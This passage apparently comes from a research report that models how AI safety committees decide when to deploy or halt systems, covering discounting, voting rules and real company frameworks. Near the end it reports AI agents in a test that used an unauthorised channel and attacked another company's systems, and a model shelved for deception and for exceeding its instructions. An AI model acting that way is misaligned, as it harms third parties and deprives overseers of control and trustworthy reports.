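Unequal valuations can also leave the committee without a weak equilibrium. *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules* studies a decision-maker who bears a fluctuating cost of x a year and can end it by paying K once. If x has no trend, ending the cost is worth x/r − K to a member with discount rate r. Deploying the system with the immediate harm is the same problem with K = 20.

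Smooth pasting, the method of choosing the threshold at which the kink disappears, always yields one candidate in this problem. The paper proves that the candidate is an equilibrium exactly when

∫ γ dF ≥ ∫ r dF × ∫ (γ − 1)/r dF,

and that if the inequality fails, no stopping rule of any shape is an equilibrium.

The committee in the table passes this test, with 1.96 on the left side and 1.26 on the right. At a volatility of 10% it barely passes, with 3.27 against 3.24, and at 9% it fails, with 3.56 against 3.70.

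The failure at 9% comes from two requirements that conflict:

- **Planners just below the threshold must be willing to wait.** This requires a threshold of at most 0.87. If it were higher, waiting would be worth less than deploying immediately.
- **A planner at the threshold must be willing to deploy.** A year's delay gives up a benefit of x but also postpones the harm of 20, which is worth 4.5% of 20, or 0.90, to the average member. The threshold must therefore be at least 0.90.

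No threshold satisfies both. The committee could still deploy in every state, which is always a mild equilibrium, but it would then deploy even when the benefit is close to zero.

Wide disagreement over discount rates has the same effect as low volatility. If the volatility is 20% and one member discounts at 1%, the test fails once the other member's rate exceeds about 18.6%. More generally, the paper shows that the test fails for any two-member group if the higher rate is high enough. The paper presents this as a warning about non-exponential discounting in general, but the problem has a narrower source. With a common payoff of x − I, the failure cannot occur however far apart the members' rates are, provided they all exceed the drift.

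### Evidence from dividends

The closest published analysis of unequal valuations under a curved φ concerns a company that pays dividends. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (Cao, Guan and colleagues, 2026) applies Deng and colleagues' formula to shareholders who discount at different rates. The company's surplus grows on average but fluctuates, and the company fails if the surplus reaches zero. Paying a dividend reduces the surplus, which makes failure more likely.

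The natural rule is a barrier: keep the surplus at or below a level k and pay out anything above it. Write y(k, r) for the value, when the surplus is at the barrier, of all future dividends to a shareholder with discount rate r. If the surplus grows by μ a year on average, an equilibrium barrier must satisfy

∫ φ′(y(k, r)) × [ μ − r y(k, r) ] dF(r) = 0.

As in the deployment condition, the planner evaluates φ′ at each person's own valuation. Dividends arrive over many years, so patient shareholders value them more than impatient ones do, and φ′ does not cancel.

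For a group with more than one discount rate, Cao and colleagues prove that no barrier is an equilibrium if φ is a logarithm or a concave power such as the square root. When the surplus is far above the barrier, the rule requires a large immediate payment, which is worth the same to everyone. The differences between shareholders' valuations of later dividends are small compared with this payment, so φ′ is nearly equal for all of them and the planner behaves like one who uses a plain average. Such a planner would prefer a higher barrier, so after making the large payment, the planner would rather hold back further dividends for a while than follow the rule.

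Exponential functions of the form φ(v) = −e^(−αv)/α avoid this problem, because adding the same amount to every valuation multiplies every φ′ by the same number. Cao and colleagues prove that these functions give exactly one equilibrium barrier if α is not too large. A plain average also gives exactly one equilibrium barrier.

In their numerical example, the surplus grows by 0.1 a year with a volatility of 0.2, and shareholders discount at 3% or 7%. Their formulas give the following barriers.

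| Shareholders | Planner | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| All at 3% | any | 1.05 |
| All at 7% | any | 0.70 |
| All at 5% | any | 0.84 |
| Half at 3%, half at 7% | plain average | 0.88 |
| Half at 3%, half at 7% | exponential, α = 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Half at 3%, half at 7% | exponential, α = 0.5 | 0.82 |

With a plain average, the divided group behaves like one person who discounts at about 4.5%, so disagreement again makes the group more patient than its average member. A more concave φ makes the group less patient. At α = 0.25 the group is still slightly more patient than someone who discounts at 5%, but at α = 0.5 it is less patient.

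A concave φ leaves this company with a smaller reserve, whereas it made the AI committee wait longer. Here φ always favours the impatient shareholder, who prefers early payment to a safer company.

The proof that no barrier exists relies on the company's freedom to pay any amount and then stop. A committee that takes one irreversible step lacks that freedom, so the proof does not directly apply to deployment. The barrier equation is better evidence about the committee, because φ enters it in the same way once people value the outcome differently.

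### How discounting changes the timing of a launch

Bostrom gives the most detailed figures on how discounting affects the timing of a very powerful AI system. His model counts only people who are alive today. They have an average of 40 years left to live without the system and about 1,400 with it, unless the launch kills everyone. Safety work reduces that risk by a fixed proportion each year. The table shows the best delay in selected cases. In the last column, life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now.

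| Safety progress a year | Risk if launched today | No discounting | 3% a year | 3% a year, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | none | 29.1 years | none |
| 1% | 80% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years |
| 10% | 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | none |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 10% | 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |

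Discounting matters most when safety work is slow. If the risk halves every year, a discount rate of 3% makes almost no difference.

A short calculation from Bostrom's assumptions explains the pattern. Let d₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), d₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and s the rate at which the risk falls (0.105 for progress of 10% a year). For someone with discount rate r, a successful launch is worth L = 1/(d₁ + r) years of present life. When the risk is q, waiting has two benefits per year: a year of present life, and a reduction in risk worth sqL. It costs (d₀ + r)(1 − q)L, because some people die before the launch and the others receive its benefits later. The benefits and the cost are equal at

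q = (d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + r + s).

Launch is justified once the risk has fallen to the threshold q. This rule reproduces the delays in the third and fourth columns. The discount rate r appears only in the denominator, so more impatient people accept less risk and launch later. If s is large, it makes up most of the denominator, so r has little effect.

Bostrom's model has the pattern of immediate harm and late benefit, in which the impatient member is the cautious one.

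If life after launch is Q times as good as life now, the threshold becomes

q = [ d₀ + r − (d₁ + r)/Q ] / (d₀ + r + s).

The discount rate now appears in the numerator too, because part of the benefit begins as soon as the launch succeeds. The next table applies the two formulas to the two committee members, assuming that the system is 50% likely to cause a catastrophe if launched today and that safety progress is 10% a year.

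| | Patient member (1%) | Impatient member (8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | launch at 17% risk, after 10.1 years | launch at 12% risk, after 13.9 years |
| Life longer and twice as good | launch at 21% risk, after 8.2 years | launch at 31% risk, after 4.6 years |

Whether the more impatient members prefer an earlier or a later launch than the others depends on the assumed quality of life after launch, Q. They prefer an earlier one only if Q exceeds 1 + (d₀ − d₁)/s. This threshold is about 1.2 when safety improves by 10% a year and about 3.4 when it improves by 1%. Bostrom lists people with higher discount rates, along with the old and the sick, among those who should prefer an early launch. In his own model, this holds for people with higher discount rates only if Q is above the threshold.

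Even if two members agree on the risk, the rate of safety progress and each other's discount rates, they may not know which of them should prefer earlier deployment until they also agree on how much better life would become after it.

Bostrom also considers a world in which other medical advances reduce the death rate to 1/1,400 before launch. Few people then die because of a delay, which mainly postpones a better quality of life. Patient people mind that less, so in this case they are more cautious about launching. In one scenario, the system is ready now and the initial risk is 50%. The best delay is then 6.3 years at a discount rate of 3% and 14.9 years at 1.5%. At an initial risk of 80%, the delays are 18.0 and 33.8 years. These figures also assume that people put less value on each additional year of an already long life.

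Earlier models, which Bostrom summarises, mostly measure outcomes for humanity as a whole. Binder's 2021 model compares the risk of launching with the danger that builds up while the world waits. A 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones starts with AI already in use, speeding up economic growth but carrying a constant yearly risk of extinction. A planner chooses how long to keep running it, so the final step is to halt it. That choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer. If AI also reduces mortality, the planner accepts a much higher total risk.

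Whose survival a committee member cares about can affect how long they would wait more than their discount rate does. Suppose a member cares about the survival of humanity instead of the lives of people now living, and believes that without the system humanity faces an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which a successful launch would remove. Replacing the death rates in the first threshold formula with these risks lowers the acceptable risk at launch to 0.9% for a member who discounts at 1%, and to 0.5% for one who discounts at 8%. If the initial risk is 50% and safety progress is 10% a year, the first would wait about 39 years instead of 10, and the second about 43 instead of 14. Caring about humanity's survival instead of living people adds almost 30 years to each delay, while the difference in discount rates adds only about four.

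## Votes, vetoes and binding commitments in place of a planner

Most committees vote, and a motion passes if enough members support it. Few maximise a weighted sum of valuations the way a planner does. In the halting model, voting removes the planner's inconsistency but lets one member's discount rate determine the outcome.

### The deciding member

In this example, a committee of five votes at every moment on whether to halt the earlier project, with K = 1, a drift of 2% and a volatility of 20%. A halt needs q votes. Three members discount at 1% a year and would each halt at 0.41 if deciding alone. The other two discount at 8% and would each halt at 0.67.

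Rank the members from the most to the least impatient. The deciding member is number q in this ranking, because a halt passes once she joins the q − 1 members who wanted it earlier. Let b be the threshold she would choose alone, and suppose everyone expects the committee to halt there. The votes then go as follows:

- **Above b, the committee waits.** Halting is worth 1 − x and waiting for b is worth (1 − b)(b/x)^f. The two are equal at b. As x rises from b, the value of halting falls by 1 per unit, while the value of waiting at first falls by f(1 − b)/b. This is exactly 1 for the deciding member and less for more patient members, and the decline slows as x rises. All of them therefore prefer to wait, which leaves at most q − 1 votes for a halt.
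- **At b, the committee halts.** The deciding member and everyone more impatient would lose from even a short delay, so the halt has its q votes.
- **Well below b, every member votes to halt.** The patient members would have liked to wait for a lower value. But if the others will halt a moment later anyway, a delay only postpones the payoff.

The committee cannot sustain any threshold other than b. If it expected to halt at a higher threshold, the deciding member and everyone at least as patient would gain from a short delay and vote against halting. If it expected to halt at a lower one, she and everyone at least as impatient would vote to halt earlier.

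The rule is also time-consistent. The deciding member discounts at a constant rate, so she will want the same threshold next year, and the committee will keep to it as long as she remains the deciding member. The members don't need to foresee later votes, because the outcome is the same if each votes to halt whenever the project's value is below their own threshold.

Two published theorems come close to this case, though none appears to cover it exactly, and Deng and colleagues do not study voting. *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?* (Chan and Suen, 2012) models a committee that gathers evidence before choosing between two final options. If the members differ only in their discount rates and a choice needs k votes, the k-th most impatient member alone determines the outcome. *Belief Polarization and Investment* (Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak, 2019) models a vote on abandoning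 a project whose cash flow follows a geometric Brownian motion. The members share a discount rate but expect different growth, and the group abandons the project at the threshold of the member whose vote completes the majority.

Voting therefore complies with Jackson and Yariv's theorem by producing a dictator, whom the voting rule selects.

### Quorums and defaults

The rules lead to these thresholds for the committee of five. The last column gives the median time until a project worth 1 today reaches each threshold.

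| Rule | Threshold | Median time until the halt |
|---|---|---|
| One or two votes suffice to halt | 0.67 | 9 years |
| Plain average of valuations | 0.55 | 20 years |
| Three, four or five votes needed to halt | 0.41 | 43 years |

Changing from three votes to two moves the threshold by 0.25. Under a plain average, moving all the weight from one type of member to the other would move it by the same amount.

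The default matters as much as the number of votes. If the project continues unless four of the five members vote to halt it, any two members can keep it going, and it ends at 0.41. If it ends unless four vote to continue, any two can stop it, and it ends at 0.67.

Majority voting ignores how strongly the minority feels. If the two impatient members discounted at 20% instead of 8%, the plain average would rise from 0.55 to 0.63, while the majority's threshold would stay at 0.41. But members also gain nothing by exaggerating under majority rule. An impatient member who claimed an f of 5 instead of 2 could push the threshold to 0.65 under a plain average, but could not change a majority vote this way because that member already votes to halt.

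A vote on deployment also has a deciding member, but she may not be the most patient or the most impatient, because members value deployment differently. In the earlier two-member examples, requiring unanimity to deploy lets the member who wants to wait longer decide. When the harm is late, this is the patient member, who waits until the yearly benefit reaches 4.14, while a planner with the concave φ would deploy at 1.49. When the harm is immediate, it is the impatient member, who waits until the benefit reaches 2.62, almost the same as the planner's 2.59. A veto therefore protects the more reluctant member even where a concave φ has little effect.

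Real committees' decisions may depend less on the quorum than these calculations suggest. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, had groups decide by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Outcomes differed clearly between the rules when participants could not talk first, but when they could, the differences shrank considerably and decisions improved under every rule.

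People also adjust their votes to the quorum. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) describes how the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson, wanting to invest in more companies, let a single committee member approve an investment. The paper finds that requiring fewer yes votes makes each member less willing to vote yes, which can cancel the intended effect. *The option to wait in collective decisions* (Messner and Polborn, 2008) finds that supermajority rules, which require more yes votes, may make individual voters less conservative about starting an irreversible project. Members in the halting example do not adjust their votes in these ways, because everyone knows the payoffs and has a fixed preferred threshold.

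### Whether voting beats averaging

*Discounting by committee* (Millner and Heal, 2018) compares the two methods for a public asset that grows at a fixed rate, such as a sovereign wealth fund. A new committee meets at each moment and decides only how much to consume then. Its members disagree about pure time preference, but the mix of opinions is the same in every committee.

If each committee maximises a weighted sum of its members' valuations, the usual time inconsistency leads every committee to leave the saving to the next one. If the committees vote instead, they follow the plan that the median member would choose alone. A majority always prefers this plan to the result of maximising a weighted sum, whatever the weights.

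Voting can even do better than averaging by the averaging committee's own standard. Using answers from the survey by Drupp and colleagues, Millner and Heal find that an averaging committee with logarithmic utility spends like one person who discounts at the mean rate, 1.15%. Judged by its own weighted sum, the committee would prefer the spending of someone with a rate close to zero. Voting yields the median rate, 0.53%, which is closer to that. When extra consumption loses its value faster than under logarithmic utility, voting does better if the asset returns less than about 2% a year, but averaging can do better at higher returns.

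The results for the committee of five are also mixed. The three patient members always prefer the majority's threshold of 0.41 to the planner's 0.55. Which method gives the higher plain average of all five valuations depends on the project's value today. If the project is worth 1, the average is 0.231 under the planner's rule and 0.229 under majority voting. If it is worth 2, the average is 0.122 under the planner's rule and 0.125 under voting. Voting has the higher average whenever the project is worth more than about 1.17, because a halt is then so distant that the patient members' valuations dominate the average.

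### When there is no stable deciding member

The deciding-member result assumes a single choice between halting and waiting. With a third option, a majority can go round in circles. Suppose three members multiply a benefit by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for each year of delay, and consider the two plans from the earlier example along with a full rebuild:

| Option | Patient (0.9) | Middle (0.7) | Impatient (0.5) |
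|---|---|---|---|
| Follow today's test (4.7 now and 10 in two years, on average) | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| Deploy in a year for 14 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 7.0 |
| Rebuild, and deploy in two years for 19.8 | 16.0 | 9.7 | 5.0 |

Two members prefer the test to deploying in a year, two prefer deploying in a year to the rebuild, and two prefer the rebuild to the test. If the committee votes between two options and then between the winner and the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins. The chair can therefore get any of the three results by choosing the order.

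A second decision can cause trouble even if each vote has only two options. In an example by Garlappi and colleagues, an optimist and a pessimist must agree both to start a project and, later, to abandon it. They expect its cash flow to grow by 3% and 1% a year respectively. The optimist wants to abandon later and both must agree, so the optimist controls the timing. Suppose the project pays 0.03 a year at first, costs 1.10 to start and returns 1 when abandoned, with the example's discount rate of 5% and volatility of 30%. The pessimist values it at 1.13 if the pessimist chooses when to abandon it, but at only 1.08 if the optimist chooses, so the pessimist votes against starting, even though each member would start it if they had full control. Letting the pessimist decide when to abandon would make both better off, since the optimist would still value the project at 1.59.

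With an odd number of members and simple majority rule, the same median member controls both votes, so this problem disappears. But Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak (*Group-Managed Real Options*, 2022) find that it returns in groups of any size if the group also chooses when to start. No median member can then represent the group. The group invests later than an individual would and rejects some projects that most of its members would undertake alone.

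Changes in membership can also have a large effect. If an impatient newcomer replaces one of the three patient members, the majority's threshold rises from 0.41 to 0.67, while the plain average rises only from 0.55 to 0.60. The new committee would end a project worth 0.6 at its first meeting, whereas the old one would have continued it for years.

Expecting to lose control can also make the patient members halt earlier. Suppose the project is worth 0.5. If the patient majority will stay in control, it waits, because waiting is worth 0.513 to each of its members. If an impatient majority will take over in a year, waiting until then is worth only about 0.488, and the patient members are better off halting now. Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, describe the same effect in work by Tabellini and Alesina, where a median voter who expects to lose control becomes too eager to take irreversible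 steps.

Side payments also undermine the quorum. At a value of 0.6, each impatient member would gain 0.12 from halting now instead of at 0.41, and each patient member would lose 0.05. The two impatient members could each pay 0.03 to the same patient member for the third vote, and all three would be better off. If members could make such deals freely at every date, the total gain would matter more than the number of votes, and the committee would move back towards the plain average and its inconsistency.

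Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak (2017) find in *Ambiguity and the corporation* that a company whose insiders combine their beliefs using fixed weights also makes inconsistent plans, and that trading financial claims may restore efficient investment. A safety committee could hardly let its members sell votes, but they can still trade support across decisions.

### Learning who gains

The halting model also assumes that news affects every member alike. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici 2010) instead models voters who share a discount rate but learn at different times whether a new policy suits them. A safe option pays everyone the same steady amount. The new policy is risky, paying more than that on average to the voters it suits and nothing to the rest. Voters learn that it suits them when they receive their first payment from it, and until then they think this less and less likely. At every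 moment a majority chooses between the two options, and returning to the safe one ends the learning for good.

Sharing control makes voters less willing to experiment because a majority may abandon a policy that suits them or, once its winners form a majority, keep one that does not. In one of the paper's numerical cases, a person deciding alone keeps experimenting until the chance of being a winner falls to 1%. When the known winners are one short of a majority, the paper's formula gives a cut-off of 1.1% for a group of three, 2.5% for 17 and 8.2% for 101. A voter who saw no value in learning would stop at 10%. A large group can even refuse a test that would instantly reveal who gains.

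Good news for one voter makes the others more willing to continue the policy, as long as the winners remain a minority, because the policy is then more likely to survive if it turns out to suit those others too. A benevolent planner would always experiment for at least as long as the majority does.

The result changes when the risky option pays steadily but occasionally causes severe harm to the people it does not suit. Each month without harm makes the other voters more confident. Strulovici finds that a majority may still be too reluctant to start, but can also continue for too long, because voters who have not been harmed ignore the losses of those who have. This version is closer to an AI system already in limited use, whose harms may fall on a few groups at first.

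In the version with good news, no fixed quorum is best in every case, but a quorum that rises on a schedule set in advance achieves what the planner would choose. If the policy is worth continuing, the number of known winners should grow over time, so the rule can require increasing support.

*Collective experimentation* (Freer, Martinelli and Wang, 2020) reports a laboratory test of a simple version of this model. Majority rule produced better results than the rule that is best in theory, which allows no votes in the middle stages of the experiment. This gives reason to doubt that real groups would benefit from giving up their intermediate votes, though a laboratory game leaves out the pressures that build up over years.

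### Deliberation and the impatient member

Chan and Suen's model fits a company that can keep testing a finished AI system until it chooses one of two final options, such as deploying the system or cancelling it. Committee members watch the same evidence about which option is right, and each votes for one option or abstains. They can differ in their discount rates and in how much evidence they need before they prefer one option to the other.

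When members differ in both their patience and the option they favour, one extremely impatient member can ruin deliberation under majority rule. This member will accept either option on slight evidence to finish. Members who favour deployment therefore fear that a small run of bad results will give the other side a majority, so they vote to deploy sooner. Those who favour cancelling fear the reverse and vote to cancel sooner, which makes the first group hurry even more. The committee can end up deciding almost immediately, with hardly any regard for which option is right.

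An extremely patient member has no comparable influence. Neither side can win this member's vote without overwhelming evidence, so both look for support elsewhere.

A supermajority rule prevents the rush. In a committee of five, requiring four votes for either final option rules out a near-instant decision even if two members are extremely impatient, but it can also make the others deliberate for too long. In a numerical example by Chan and Suen, two patient factions lean slightly towards different options. Alone, each would choose its favoured option once that option was 73% likely to be right, but would require 83% for the other. With a group of impatient swing voters and majority rule, the committee chooses either option at 71% or lower. Under a supermajority rule, it waits for 82%. If the evidence is evenly balanced at the start, both factions prefer the supermajority rule.

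In this model, a majority prefers majority rule if members differ only in patience or only in which option they favour. The case for a supermajority therefore depends on members differing in both.

In *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (2018), Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues combine this model with related work by Lizzeri and Yariv. They find that more patient members, more varied preferences and rules closer to unanimity all lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. They also find that all members of a balanced committee would rather let a moderate chair decide when to stop deliberating than require unanimity.

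Those results are theoretical. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues had individuals and groups gather costly information. When participants could stop at any point, their behaviour changed as the search went on. In Chan and Suen's model, by contrast, members use the same evidence thresholds throughout.

### Binding the committee in advance

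A committee that votes and has a stable deciding member does not need to bind itself to be consistent. Binding rules matter more if its membership will change, or if its members usually compromise, which makes the committee behave like a planner. The table compares four arrangements for the committee of five when the project is worth 1 today. The values are plain averages across members. In the last two columns, the committee has just learned that volatility is 30% instead of 20%.

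| Arrangement | Threshold at 20% | Value at 20% | Threshold at 30% | Value at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner free to revise | 0.55 | 0.231 | 0.37 | 0.375 |
| Majority vote | 0.41 | 0.229 | 0.21 | 0.370 |
| Threshold fixed in advance | 0.50 | 0.234 | 0.50 | 0.343 |
| Officer who discounts at 2% | 0.50 | 0.234 | 0.31 | 0.380 |

A threshold fixed in advance stops the planner from abandoning a plan to wait. When the project's value is 1, the best plan is to halt if it falls to about 0.50, but once the value drops to 0.55 the planner would rather halt immediately. Keeping to 0.50 gains about 1%. If the committee then learns that volatility is 30%, the same rule leaves it about 8% worse off than if it had stayed free to revise the threshold.

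A better rule would state in advance how the threshold depends on volatility, so that only unforeseen news would cause a loss. Committing to an action for a set period causes a larger loss, because the committee can't respond even to news that everyone expected. Strulovici notes that voting once every five years amounts to a series of such commitments.

**A supermajority to reverse a halt** applies only if the company can restart the project. It prevents a small change in membership from undoing the decision. If three of five members voted for the halt, replacing one of them with an opponent would let a simple majority restart the project. If a restart required four votes, at least two of them would have to be replaced. The drawback is that two unconvinced members can keep the project halted even after new tests show that the company has fixed the fault. Members who foresee this may refuse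 to support even a temporary halt, much as the pessimist refused to start a project that somebody else would control.

Because such a rule makes a halt hard to undo, it also matters how easily the committee can impose one. Moldovanu and Rosar study a large electorate that repeatedly chooses between a reversible and an irreversible option. A simple majority may quickly choose the irreversible option even when society would do best never to choose it. Voters who expect it to be chosen soon anyway see little point in holding out, even if all of them would prefer that it never were. A large enough supermajority requirement for the irreversible option prevents this outcome, and they find that setting the requirement too low can do much more harm than setting it too high.

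A waiting period between a decision and its effect can stop a committee from giving in to impatience at the last moment. In the earlier two-member example, the committee planned to deploy in year 2 for a benefit of 14, but when year 1 arrived it deployed at once for 10. If deployment required a year's notice, the committee would give no notice today for year 1, because it still prefers year 2. In year 1 it would be unable to deploy at once and would give notice for year 2. The notice period does not protect plans made further ahead. If deploying after the extra year's work brought a benefit of 13 instead of 14, the committee would still plan two years ahead to do the work, but would then give notice for the earlier date.

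In *Brexit Dynamic Voting with an Irreversible Option*, an earlier version of their paper, Moldovanu and Rosar consider requiring the irreversible option to win two votes in a row. This safeguard also prevents the hasty outcome, and it doesn't require anyone to find exactly the right supermajority.

Waiting periods are harmful when new information means the committee should act quickly. Delaying a beneficial deployment by a year reduces its value by only about 8%, even for the impatient members, but delaying an urgent halt could harm everyone far more. A notice period therefore makes more sense for deployment than for halting, since a committee that halts too soon can often restart.

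**Delegating to one officer** with a constant discount rate also prevents the planner's reversals. An officer who discounts at 2% would halt the example project at 0.50, the same as the best fixed threshold. But the officer can respond to news. When volatility changes, the officer does better in the table than a fixed threshold or a free planner.

The committee would have to give up the power to overrule the officer. When the project's value falls to 0.54, an immediate halt is worth 0.460 to the average member and waiting until it falls to 0.50 is worth 0.456, so the committee would want to take the decision back. Protecting the officer from dismissal prevents this, but also protects an officer who misreads new evidence. Choosing the officer raises the quorum question again, since a majority of the five would rather appoint someone who discounts at 1% and halts at 0.41.

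The same majority would vote against fixing the threshold at 0.50. That rule raises the average valuation but lowers each patient member's from 0.314 to 0.306. Moldovanu and Rosar cite a more general result by Roessler and colleagues, which holds for a broad class of problems. If the same people hold power in both the vote on a commitment and the later decisions, the group cannot settle on a commitment that improves on its usual outcome, because some majority always prefers another plan.

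Agreement is easier before members know who will gain. In Strulovici's model, all voters start with the same prospects, so they would unanimously commit to the planner's policy at the outset. If they can set the quorum only one vote at a time, the policy can break down, because once some voters know they are winners, the others choose the next quorum for their own benefit.

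## How AI companies and governments take the decision

The committees in the earlier examples had known members and a fixed way of combining opinions, but real decisions involve several groups. At OpenAI, staff give advice, executives decide, and a board committee can block their decisions.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks three of them: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

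OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews each model's capabilities and safeguards. It can recommend deployment or stronger safeguards, or ask for more tests. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The advisory group cannot block a release even if it is unanimous, so the deciding member is an executive unless the board steps in.

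OpenAI announced its board's safety committee in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2025). That September, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that the committee would have the authority to delay releases over safety concerns. It had four members at the time and was chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter.

The committee's position changed when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by lawyers and policy advocates critical of the restructuring, reports that a nonprofit controls the restructured company and that the committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, can require safety measures, including a halt to a release. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more information before its final review.

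OpenAI has not published the board resolution or the contract that define the committee's powers. These documents presumably state how many members must agree and what happens if they don't. A tie blocks a release that needs the committee's approval, but lets it go ahead if the committee can only order a delay. Not For Private Gain describes a right to approve releases, while Peters described a power to delay them.

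The committee's independence is also in doubt. As of September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff of their own.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters, starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI does not deploy a model if its remaining risk is too high. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI must write down why, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

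OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking this second framework. But Not For Private Gain points out that the framework omits the rule about halting development at the Critical threshold, which appears only in the older document. OpenAI still uses both documents.

One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability, that its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy, is closely related to discounting. It excludes slow harms that the company could still correct. Such harms did not divide the members in the earlier deployment example, since both would deploy the system and withdraw it later. A slow harm that nobody could correct meets this criterion but would still divide them, and the criterion does not specify how much weight to give it.

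### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the White House accord

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish safety frameworks, and under the 2025 versions insiders took the decision, as at OpenAI. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were sufficient. Before going ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allowed the general release of a model that had reached a critical level of capability only after a governance body within the company had accepted the case for its safety.

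The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments, so the companies still decide when to deploy.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes mandatory testing of the largest models by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a deployment that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. A government agency would become the deciding member for a halt, though a release would still require the company to want it.

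### OpenAI's training pause and the cancelled model

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel and that around 700 took part in the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it.

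OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In this type of training, a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company used the pause to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily, according to Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

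OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. The company wanted evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved well and that its safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold but judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

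OpenAI's posts attribute these decisions to the company as a whole and do not name the people who made them. They describe the kind of evidence that would end the pause but give no threshold for it.

OpenAI had planned to launch the next version of the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

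Outside experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but could not judge how the company had reached it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford notes that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it means for a model to stay within its scope and authorisation, and argues that such decisions should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

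### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

Anthropic announced two main delays on 30 November, with different conditions for ending them. In the announcement, which StanislavKrym reproduces, the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models.

The six-week delay gives researchers time to improve safety and security. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, instead describes it as a delay to the release of the latest model, and reports that Amodei may extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. The release pause has no set end date and lasts until Anthropic has improved its misuse classifiers (filters that detect harmful requests), which the company had found were not good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its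 own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

The release pause is closer to a stopping rule, because its end depends on the state of the filters. The six-week delay is a minimum period followed by a judgement. In both cases Anthropic decides whether it has done enough, although outsiders will see more of the evidence. Amodei announced that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have much the same access to Anthropic's models as employees do.

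### What a six-week delay costs

A six-week delay lowers the present value of a benefit by 0.1% for a member who discounts at 1% a year, and by 0.9% for one who discounts at 8%. The figures for OpenAI's two-week pause are 0.04% and 0.3%. A member would have to discount at about 45% a year for a six-week delay to lower the present value by 5%.

A short test leaves little room for disagreement. In the release problem from the opening section, where the test takes a year, the two members disagree about running it if they believe the risk is between 1.0% and 7.1%. If the test took six weeks, they would disagree only if they believed the risk was between 0.1% and 0.9%. Above 0.9%, both would want the test.

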